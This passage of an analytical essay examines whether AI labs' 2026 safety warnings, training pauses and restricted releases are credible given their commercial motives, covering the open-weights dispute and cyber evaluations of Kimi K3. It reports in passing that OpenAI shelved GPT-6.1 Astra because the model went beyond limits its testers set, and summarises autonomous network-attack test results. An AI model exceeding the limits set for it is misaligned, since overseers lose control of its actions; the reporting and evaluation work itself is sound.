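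This restraint had limits. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws, about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model. The partners got a real but short head start, and how much it improved safety depended on how quickly they and others used it.

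OpenAI's restraint in 2026 mostly followed accidents. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had stopped one kind of training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and introduced new security controls. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In early September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it had rated at the highest danger level on its own scale for cyberattacks, but restricted the full cyber abilities to a small group. Later that month, after more incidents, it paused training of its latest models again.

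At the end of September OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor that hadn't reliably stayed within the limits its testers set. KTVU attributes the decision to concerns the company's researchers raised. Cancelling the launch of a flagship model is expensive for a company preparing to sell shares, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how much revenue it expected.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He called the delay substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and said no incident had caused it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that small-scale research continued. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from teams that train and run its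 models, and was moving more than 100 others.

Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that staff used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems. The fixes are useful, but they also show that a company asking others to be careful with dangerous models had many security problems of its own. Anthropic also postponed the full internal use of one advanced model and paused the general release of new ones.

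The pause didn't stop Anthropic's products from reaching the market. The company had released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Tech Trenches reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. ot.gr (2026) notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models and said they had meant to pace the work, not stop it. That is consistent with what Amodei had written, but it is less than many readers of a call to slow down would have expected.

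### Fourteen days and sixty days

Amodei's outline for legislation would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, so that people can study each model before it starts improving its successor. Anthropic itself is trying a wait of 14 days. Amodei says that even a short wait stops a new model from going straight to work on the next generation, and that Anthropic may lengthen it.

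The gap between the restraint Anthropic asks of others and its own conduct looks hypocritical, but it is weak evidence of whether the company is sincere. Anthropic could lose most of its lead if it alone waited 60 to 90 days after every model, and sincere and cynical labs alike would prefer a law that also binds their rivals.

Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic keeps to the 14-day wait. During the wait, staff may use a new model for research on safety and security, and Anthropic decides what counts as such research. Work that makes a model follow instructions better can also make it more useful, so it will often be unclear which work qualifies. Tech Trenches complains that Amodei doesn't mention anyone checking the 14 days or publishing a log of who used the model and for what. Such a log would be easy for Anthropic to publish, and the lack of one is a better reason for criticism than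 the length of the wait.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents all these voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. This is at least candid, given what happened to the 2023 pledge, but it also means that Anthropic could drop the wait without breaking a promise.

### Calvin and Amodei

The fullest argument about Anthropic's record took place on X in October 2026, after its draft bill leaked. On 19 October Calvin wrote that the company was still avoiding the heart of the issue in its answer to critics. He listed nine complaints, which thezvi reproduces. They included a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion in computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and Anthropic's own figure that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development work. The other five were the abandoned pause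 pledge, the weaker compliance framework, the letter to Congress, the draft bill, and a remark after the September White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place".

Amodei replied two days later and took the criticism seriously. He said the first four items were ordinary business that predated his call to slow down, and he defended the changes to the safety policies. He accepted that the company could have handled the letter, the remark and the bill better. He then listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had been commercially costly and good for safety.

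Some of those nine are good evidence that Anthropic will give up money. It refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, including those operating through other countries. Its safeguards against biological weapons block so much legitimate biology that rival companies advertise their looser rules. Amodei said that Anthropic's public dispute with the Pentagon in February over military uses of its models could have seriously damaged the company's future. Outsiders can observe all of this without trusting his account.

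But only a few of the nine involve limiting access to the company's models. Most of the others concern political positions, published reports and a gift of shares to a public benefit fund, and none involves training models more slowly. Calvin's first four items were about speed, so the two men were partly arguing about different things. Mowshowitz thinks both lists have merit. He agrees that Amodei's decisions were expensive, but suspects that in several cases the company was forced into them by considerations the public can't see.

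Amodei's main defence was his "race to the top", the idea that a company at the frontier can raise standards for the whole industry by example. But this can justify almost any acceleration, since each new model keeps Anthropic influential. In a footnote to his November essay, he concedes that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could lose some ground and still keep its influence, and the theory doesn't justify everything on Calvin's list.

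WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, an outside group, spent August to late October inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought AI assistance was a large part of the reason. The estimate shows that Anthropic, which asked the industry to slow down, had been speeding up. Because it compares one year with the next, it can't show whether Anthropic slowed down after Amodei's September essay.

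### What else could explain the costly acts

Caution is one explanation for each decision to hold back. Critics have suggested other explanations, which vary in how well they fit particular cases.

| Decision | Date and first-hand account | Cost to the firm | Explanations other than caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits access to Mythos | February to June 2026; Amodei's post on X | General sales for about four months and part of its lead | Fear of lawsuits, advertising, too little computing power to serve everyone |
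| OpenAI pauses one kind of training | August 2026; OpenAI's own announcement | Two weeks of that work | Pressure after the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026; OpenAI's statements to the press | A flagship launch | A product that customers couldn't rely on |
| Anthropic delays its next training run | November 2026 to January 2027; prospectus and Amodei's essay | At least six weeks of a lead measured in months | Protecting trade secrets, an ordinary gap between training runs, publicity |
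| Anthropic waits before using new models in research | Announced November 2026; Amodei's essay | Up to 14 days for each model | Publicity for the law Amodei wants |

Sacks's point that slowing down is good business fits GPT-6.1 Astra best. Few customers want an agent that goes beyond its instructions, so a lab with no concern for the public might have shelved it too. Concerns about reliability don't explain the limits on Mythos, which Anthropic withheld because of how capable it was. Fear of lawsuits from victims of attacks carried out with the model could explain them, but outsiders can hardly distinguish that fear from concern for the victims.

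Fear of lawsuits is a weaker explanation for delaying a training run, because a model that doesn't exist yet can't harm anyone. Preventing theft is a more plausible commercial motive. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, which was meant to protect model weights and intellectual property from theft, according to NDTV's report of the filing. A month later, Amodei's essay added another reason, better alignment, which means making the model behave as its makers intend. Any company would protect its most valuable asset from thieves, although stolen weights would also endanger the public.

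The prospectus is some evidence against the charge that the delay was publicity for the share sale. Anthropic disclosed the delay among the risks to investors, an unlikely place for publicity, and warned that safety measures might slow its progress against rivals and reduce revenue. Mowshowitz argues in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company played down its willingness to pay for safety in the filing and said that pacing had to happen across the industry. The essay that presented the delay as an example to others came eleven days after trading began, too late to affect the price at which Anthropic sold its shares.

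Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 kept coming in the same weeks as its product launches and fundraising. They did, but a company that releases models every month or two and raises money several times a year will have such coincidences whatever it intends. The 15.9% rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of the announcement isn't conclusive either, because index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

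The prospectus also gives outsiders some reason to believe that a delay took place, since a company that lies to investors can face heavy penalties. It doesn't show that Anthropic would otherwise have started training in November. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether the company had just finished a round of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another answered that a false claim this public would tempt an employee to expose it. That risk may discourage lying, but it is weak evidence that the claim is true, because few employees may know the original schedule.

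The staff transfers are harder to dismiss as evidence of restraint. Moving more than 100 people, including some leaders of work on making models more capable, is a sacrifice even if the training run would have started in January anyway. Colleagues would notice if the transferred staff kept doing their old jobs, and evaluators working inside the company could confirm the move.

Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want caution from everyone else. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) reports that the company warned investors a serious incident at any lab could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Its requests for restraint would make sense even if it cared only about profit. The best evidence that it also acts out of caution comes from decisions that cost it money and brought no obvious commercial return, such as delaying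 the first Claude and refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies.

January will be a clearer test, because Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if its security and alignment aren't good enough by then. But he hasn't published the standard, so if training begins on time, outsiders won't know whether Anthropic met it or lowered it.

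## Does a commercial motive make a safety warning less believable?

Anthropic would profit from some of the rules it asks for, and it has practised only part of the restraint it recommends. A developer who knows this still has to decide whether to believe the company when it next warns that some kind of model is dangerous. The answer depends largely on whether the company offers evidence that others can check or asks them to take its word.

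### Arguments and testimony

Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that her roof beams are rotten and offers to replace them. If she believes him because he knows about roofs, she is relying on his testimony. He earns money if she believes him, so she has good reason to discount it. But if he takes her up a ladder and pushes a screwdriver deep into the wood, he has given her an argument, and the soft wood supports it whether or not he is honest.

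The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. The homeowner would commit it if she watched the screwdriver sink into the beam and still concluded that the beam was sound because the roofer wanted work. Anyone who concludes that the models must be safe because the large labs profit from warning about them makes the same mistake.

Dismissing an argument because of the speaker's motive is a fallacy, but most arguments rest partly on the speaker's word. A roofer who shows a homeowner a damaged beam chose which beam to show her, and an AI lab chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. Motive is relevant to whatever the listener has to take on trust. A critic may therefore discount Anthropic's account of an unreleased model quite heavily, but has much less reason to discount its warnings about open-weight models, which outsiders can test.

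### What a warning is worth

An example with invented numbers can illustrate the discount. Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain class of models is dangerous. Out of 1,000 such classes, 200 would be dangerous and 800 harmless. A disinterested expert warns about 80% of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, about 10% of the harmless ones. That makes 160 correct warnings and 80 false alarms, so a warning from this expert should raise the listener's estimate of the danger from 20% to 160 in 240, or 67%.

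A firm that profits from alarm warns about 90% of the dangerous classes, more than the expert does, but it also warns about 60% of the harmless ones, so its warning raises the chance of danger only to 27%. A firm gives something up when it holds back its own product, so it rarely does this without a reason. If it holds back half of its dangerous products and 5% of its harmless ones, holding a product back raises the chance that it is dangerous to 71%.

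| What the listener observes | How often, if dangerous | How often, if harmless | Correct signals among all signals | Chance of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert warns | 80% | 10% | 160 of 240 | 67% |
| Interested firm warns | 90% | 60% | 180 of 660 | 27% |
| Firm holds back its own product | 50% | 5% | 100 of 140 | 71% |

The commercially interested firm's warning is weak evidence, but it should still slightly raise the listener's estimate that the model is dangerous. If the firm warned equally often whether or not its models were dangerous, the estimate should stay at 20%. It should fall below 20% only if the firm warned more often about harmless models than about dangerous ones. So someone who took Anthropic for a disinterested expert and then learned of its commercial interest should lower their estimate from 67% to 27%. Lowering it to zero because of that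 interest would be the genetic fallacy.

The 71% figure for holding back a product depends on firms rarely holding back harmless ones. The labs' pauses and delays in 2026 may have other explanations, such as fear of lawsuits. If such reasons led a firm to hold back 20% of its harmless products, the figure would fall to 38%.

A good test is stronger evidence than a warning from any of these speakers. Suppose an outside test detects 90% of dangerous classes and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. For a listener who has heard no warning, a positive result raises the estimated probability of danger from 20% to 82%. A listener who has already heard the interested firm's warning ends up at 87%, only slightly higher.

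Nobody knows the real percentages, and it would take experiments to find out whether audiences discount interested speakers in this way. But the example shows that Anthropic's critics and defenders disagree mostly over the 60%. The critics think the company would warn about nearly anything, and they can point to GPT-2, a model that OpenAI held back in 2019 and that did no obvious harm. The defenders think a false alarm would embarrass a company whose reputation rests on its judgment.

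### The open-weights dispute of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish the model's weights by 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the largest of any open-weight model, and concedes that it trailed the best closed models. Moonshot had a commercial motive too. Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* reports that the company, backed by Alibaba and Tencent, was seeking $2 billion from investors and might soon list its shares in Hong Kong.

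Washington reacted within days. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, claimed to have evidence that Moonshot had improperly trained K3 on the outputs of American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the prospect of sanctions, according to Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. American companies had reason to take this seriously, because earlier in the summer export controls had forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks.

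The industry answered with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The signatories argued that open weights lower costs, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and let many teams find and fix security flaws. They also admitted that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatory companies and credited Microsoft with organising them, though Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, was the campaign's public face and took it to Congress.

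Most of the signatories gain when models are cheap. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that models run on, whoever trained them. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and Together AI and Fireworks AI sell access to other developers' open-weight models. Meta and Mistral have published such models. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that build on them. Cohere also signed, as did Atreides Management, the firm of investor Gavin Baker, who blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI. A few signatories have less money at stake, such as EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that has published open models for years.

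Listeners should treat a reassurance from a company with a commercial interest the same way they treat a warning from one. Suppose a chip maker calls a class of models safe 90% of the time when it is safe and 60% of the time when it isn't. If a listener initially puts the chance of danger at 20%, the chip maker's assurance lowers that estimate only to 14%. Signatures from other companies with the same motive add little, because those companies would probably have signed in any case.

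OpenAI's signature is harder to interpret. OpenAI and Google earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, and both signed over the weekend after first staying out, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports. OpenAI has warned Washington about powerful open-weight models and about distillation, which the letter defends as an ordinary technique. But the letter also calls "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" a legitimate concern, so OpenAI could sign without dropping its complaint. On 28 July its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the joint statement by lab employees that asked for tools to slow AI development.

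A company is normally more believable when it speaks against its commercial interest. But this signature committed OpenAI to nothing, and critics had just attacked Anthropic for not signing. OpenAI also publishes a few open-weight models. It might have signed out of conviction or to avoid similar attacks, so the signature is poor evidence of how dangerous OpenAI thinks open weights are.

Anthropic was the only frontier lab that refused to sign. Critics, including Sacks, accused it of using safety to protect its closed-model business. The motive is plausible, but OpenAI and Google share it and signed, so it can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's commercial motive is less mixed than theirs, though, since it doesn't publish open-weight models or rent computers to people who run them.

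Amodei replied on 27 July in a post for Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. Instead of a ban, he asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

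The parts of this position deserve different degrees of skepticism. His rejection of the ban goes against Anthropic's commercial interest and deserves some credit, although it came after the company had already been criticized for supposedly wanting one. His claim that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation are necessary comes from an interested party, since both would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Mandatory testing would burden Anthropic's own models too, and he endorsed proposals that exempt the less capable models of start-ups and universities.

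Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that critics also called Anthropic an awkward messenger on distillation because it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The settlement weakens the company's moral authority to complain about copying, but it has no bearing on whether Moonshot copied American models or whether K3 is dangerous.

### Marginal risk

Whatever anyone's motives were, the central question in the dispute was K3's marginal risk, the danger it added to what other models already made possible. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out the version of this idea that most later work has adopted. They compared open-weight models with closed ones and with older technology, such as web search, and considered only deliberate misuse. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described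 a high-level consensus that openness should be judged by its marginal risk.

One method for assessing the risk of open models has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, establishes how much harm they already do without open models, and identifies existing defences. The analyst then gathers evidence of what the open model adds, estimates how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The order matters because existing defences affect how much harm the model adds. For example, a model can write convincing phishing emails, but filters already block many such emails whether a person or a machine wrote them, so better writing adds less harm than it first appears to.

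Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. They stressed that an incomplete study may still be right, but it can't show by itself that open models make things worse. In their own preliminary analyses, the added risk was low for automated searches for software flaws. It was considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models can learn a particular person's face and run on an ordinary laptop.

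Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations with a stake in openness, including Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub. Their finding on sexual images runs against that interest, and readers can check the reasoning, so the affiliations are a minor worry. The paper's stated limits are more important. Its method doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of openness, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

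### What open-weight models add to hacking

The low estimate for hacking assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Models have improved a great deal since 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023.

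The gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the release dates of open-weight models with those of closed models that performed equally well. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, matched closed models four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. For most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. AISI says its set-up probably slightly underestimated the open models, and that its simulated networks had no defenders.

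K3 narrowed the gap between open-weight models and the closed frontier but did not close it. On 23 July, the day before the industry letter, AISI and its American counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested K3 on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks in which a model must turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, which the best closed models achieved on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

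K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack on the simulated company network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and one of its ten attempts completed all 32. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone gives it access.

These scores can understate K3's marginal risk. The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but customers can't buy those versions. A criminal who uses a closed model faces refusals and monitoring, and the company may close the account. K3's marginal risk therefore depends on how much more it offers that criminal than a guarded closed model does, which the scores don't measure. In a preliminary test, K3 added a moderate amount of risk compared with earlier open-weight models.

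Motive matters little here, even if officials in Washington might like to see a Chinese model do badly, because ExploitBench and K3's weights are public and a sceptic can repeat that part of the work. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests that the security firm Irregular ran on its own copy of K3, which was particularly effective at turning partial access into a complete attack. However, outsiders can't repeat the tests of the unguarded closed models.

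The evidence from 2025 was more reassuring, and it came from a large lab. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models that August, Eric Wallace and colleagues retrained one to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the retrained model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and that in biology it added only marginally to what other open-weight models could do. OpenAI had an interest in this result because it wanted to publish gpt-oss, though again anyone can download the weights and test the claim. Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

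### Does openness help the defenders?

The signatories of the July letter argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own network to look for flaws without sending its data to anyone. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports a similar argument from Moonshot, that open weights help organisations secure older systems that receive little attention. The closed labs' restraint also supports the argument, because most of the world's defenders couldn't use Mythos while Anthropic limited it to a small group of partners.

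Amodei objected to the letter's assertion that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers". The signatories were a little more careful, and wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. But they offered no evidence on who gains more. Attackers receive an open-weight model on the same day as defenders. An attacker needs one flaw, while a defender has to find them all, write the repairs and persuade people to install them. But defenders know their own systems and can search them thoroughly before anybody attacks.

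Timing probably matters more than openness itself. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix flaws that an open model will soon be able to find. By its figures, that time was shrinking. An open-weight developer can also create preparation time by delaying the release of its weights. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, citing the danger of misuse, first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

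Moonshot tried a different method in October. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed hacking material from the training data to avoid extending what freely available models can do (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version without the cuts solved 90.5% of tasks and the released version solved 81%. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified these figures. The drop is small, presumably because Moonshot kept the general coding skill that much hacking depends on.

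On the same test, the older K3 solved 33.3% and a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%. Moonshot could therefore say that K3.1 Pro added nothing to the best open-weight hacking ability, even though it scored more than twice as high as K3 had three months earlier. Tse and colleagues advise developers to review the cumulative trend periodically, so that a series of such releases doesn't go unnoticed.

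Moonshot and Z.AI make their names by publishing powerful models and would gain from calling the danger imaginary, so a sceptic of Anthropic should find their caution the easiest to believe. That holds even though their caution, like that of the American labs, has other possible explanations. A week before Moonshot's announcement, China had proposed export controls on AI tools that find software vulnerabilities, and Washington was already accusing Moonshot of using banned chips.

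### Amodei's example from biology

The defenders' argument may be weakest in biology. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, and he cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up the Covid vaccines. A programmer can fix a software flaw within days of finding it, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people, and an open model that helps researchers design one doesn't remove those steps.

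The argument is sound if a model could give this kind of help to someone who couldn't manage without it. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from 2024, one of them by OpenAI, in which language models did not significantly improve people's ability to find the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. They added that information might not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also has to do the laboratory work. Those studies tested much weaker models, so they can't settle what a model of late 2026 could do. AISI warns against extending its hacking results to other fields, so K3's scores don't answer that question either.

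Amodei presents the example as a worry and says that testing should decide the matter. The signatories of the letter also favour testing, but they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That is a reasonable standard for a closed model, which its maker can withdraw after the first serious incident. For an open-weight model that might help someone start a pandemic, it would mean waiting until the harm had happened and nobody could take the model back. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework with one of the companies that standard would favour, but they want developers to retrain a model for harmful purposes before release and judge it by the worst they can make it do.

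## How can the charge weaken a norm?

Suppose a developer retrains an open-weight model at home and finds that it is now very good at breaking into hospital computers. Publishing it is legal where she lives and would make her well known. She might still hold back because she believes the warnings about such models, accepts that others may reasonably ask her not to publish, expects developers like her to hold back too, and would be ashamed to be the exception. The charge of regulatory capture can undermine each of these reasons. If she loses one, she may still hold back because of the others, but people who repeat the charge often attack several at once.

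### Losing belief in the danger

A developer who learns that Anthropic sells the closed alternative to models like hers should discount its warnings somewhat and look for independent evidence. Many people do only the first. Once a developer thinks of a company's statements as advertising, she may not open its next report, and then even a test that anyone can repeat won't convince her.

Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed in 1966 that a speaker can be more persuasive when he argues against his own interest. They gave students a newspaper interview about whether courts should be stricter or more lenient, and described the speaker to some as a criminal and to others as a respected official. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he asked for leniency, but he was about as persuasive as the official when he asked for stricter courts. A chapter on persuasion in Rozenberg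 Quarterly cites the study to explain why people trust speakers who have nothing to gain.

By this logic, a lab that calls its own products dangerous should be very convincing. The charge takes that advantage away by alleging that the warnings serve the lab's own interests, because they attract investors and lead to rules that keep out competitors.

Many Americans already see the labs' proposals this way. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,690 adults, in which 43% said the regulations AI companies had proposed for their own industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% said mainly to protect the public. Another 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% didn't know enough to say. So nearly two thirds of those with an opinion thought the proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies.

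The effect on belief may still be small if the labs' warnings never persuaded many people, as Trippenbach and colleagues argue of extinction campaigns in general. A developer may also doubt the danger for reasons unrelated to the labs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed AI experts, who are closer to developers than most survey respondents are. The 2025 study found that the experts least familiar with ideas about AI safety worried least. Unfamiliarity may make them less worried, or they may have already dismissed the subject and so not read about it.

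Each expert in the same survey received one of four texts at random. Three were by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI. The fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extreme risks. This design compares different arguments, so it can't show what happens when the same argument comes from a company that would profit from it.

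An experiment by Zhang (2026) comes closer. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each looked for 40 seconds at an invented social media post about an AI risk and rated its credibility. The post appeared to come from one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies. Zhang has published the raw responses, which other researchers can use to compare the sources, but the public description doesn't include the results.

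### Doubting the speaker's right to ask

Our developer might believe that her model is dangerous and still resent being told so by a large lab. Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) is the classic study of why such resentment matters. He interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone about everyday offences such as speeding and littering, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who considered the police and courts legitimate reported obeying the law more, even after Tyler allowed for how likely they thought they were to get caught. Their own sense of right and wrong mattered even more than their view of the police and courts.

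Their view of the authorities' legitimacy depended more on whether they thought the procedure was fair than on whether they got the result they wanted. They judged fairness by whether officials had listened, were honest and unbiased, and had tried to be fair. An accusation of capture implies that the procedure failed on all these counts, because the labs wrote the rules for themselves without hearing the people affected.

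Tyler's evidence is self-reported and concerns authorities that can fine and arrest people. The labs have no such power over independent developers, so they depend even more on seeming fair. But a developer who believes it is wrong to help people attack hospitals has a reason to refuse, whatever she thinks of Anthropic. The loss of legitimacy matters most for requests whose purpose isn't obvious, such as delaying a release while somebody else finishes a test.

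A lab that breaks its own rule adds a different problem, hypocrisy. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), by Jillian Jordan and colleagues, reports five online studies, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. In the first, 619 participants read about misconduct, such as an athlete taking banned drugs or a student cheating in an exam. They thought better of a character who condemned it, but only if they didn't know how that character behaved. In the next study, condemning an act did more for a character's reputation than denying having done it.

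Participants then judged someone who illegally downloaded music. They thought worse of him if he had condemned illegal downloading than if he had lied about doing it. But when people condemned an act and admitted that they sometimes did it themselves, participants judged them no more harshly than people who did it and kept quiet. Jordan concluded that people dislike hypocrites because condemning others makes them look more virtuous than they are.

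On this account, the gap between what Anthropic asks and what it does would matter less if the company stated it plainly. Amodei has said openly that Anthropic's 14-day wait is shorter than the 60 days or more he wants the law to require, so readers have little reason to feel deceived. Anthropic's reported decision to secretly limit its Fable 5 model gives them much more reason.

The confession also has to be about the relevant failing. In Jordan's last study, people didn't forgive a hypocrite who admitted to something equally bad but unrelated. In August 2026 Amodei called public hostility to AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust", in remarks that Willison reproduces. According to Fortune, he said the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". That may be candid, but it gives a developer who thinks Anthropic breaks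 its own safety rules no reason to forgive the company.

Honesty doesn't always help. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies with 3,545 participants. People who said that lying is sometimes acceptable, and acted accordingly, lost more standing than hypocrites who claimed that lying is always wrong. Jordan's forgiven hypocrites still endorsed the strict standard and admitted falling short of it. Together, these results suggest that a lab that doesn't wait 60 days does better to admit that it should than to say that waiting is optional.

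In *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (2019), Attari, Krantz and Weber examined whether a speaker's conduct affects support for a policy as well as opinions of the speaker. They had 3,646 American adults read about a distinguished climate researcher giving a talk. He advised the audience to use less energy and recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. Someone then asked about his own home. Half the participants read that he had a modest house and a low energy bill, and the other half that he had a large house and a high bill.

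On a scale from −1 to +1, the frugal researcher's average credibility was 0.51 and the extravagant one's was 0.07. Participants were also more willing to support a policy if the frugal researcher had recommended it, although a researcher's electricity use does not affect whether a carbon tax works. A second study found that a researcher who reformed his habits regained much of the lost credibility.

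These participants were not selected for building AI. Those in Attari's first study came from an online panel, had a median age of 34, and were better educated and more liberal than the American public. They rated a fictional man and lost nothing by their answers, whereas a developer who withholds a model gives up downloads and reputation. A developer can also test an open-weight model herself, so a speaker's habits should matter less to her. But she has an interest in publishing, so she may be more inclined than a bystander to think badly of people who ask her not to.

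The labs may also start with a worse public reputation than climate researchers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* finds that Americans view AI more negatively than climate science. The experiments therefore probably show the direction of the effect on developers but not its size.

### Why people who distrust the labs can still want a law

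Distrust of the labs hasn't turned the public against regulation. In the Verasight poll, 89% of respondents supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% wanted the government to be able to block a risky one.

Surveys have found different relationships between trust in companies and support for regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that Americans surveyed in 2023 who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support slowing or banning advanced AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses 14,239 observations from several countries, links high trust in technology firms with slightly more support for regulation. This link was about half as strong as the link between knowledge of AI and support for regulation, and in one of two estimates it could easily be due to chance. The earlier survey asked about slowdowns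 and bans, which may explain some of the difference.

Supporting a law is different from being willing to restrain oneself. A developer who thinks the labs are shaping the rules to their own advantage may want a strict law for them and still publish her own model. The law would bind the labs whether or not she trusted them, but the norm binds her only as long as she accepts it. Distrust can therefore strengthen the case for legislation while weakening the norm.

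She might listen to somebody else. A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, asked Americans whom they trust for guidance on AI safety. University researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists were among the most trusted. One in five trusted nobody, so a change of speaker wouldn't help with them.

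### How one defection can end a norm

Some developers hold back only because others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) analysed decisions of this kind, using riots as an example. He defined a person's threshold as the proportion of a group that would have to join a riot before that person did. Instigators, as he called them, would riot alone and so have a threshold of zero. Restraint can work in the same way, except that the people with the lowest thresholds sustain the norm.

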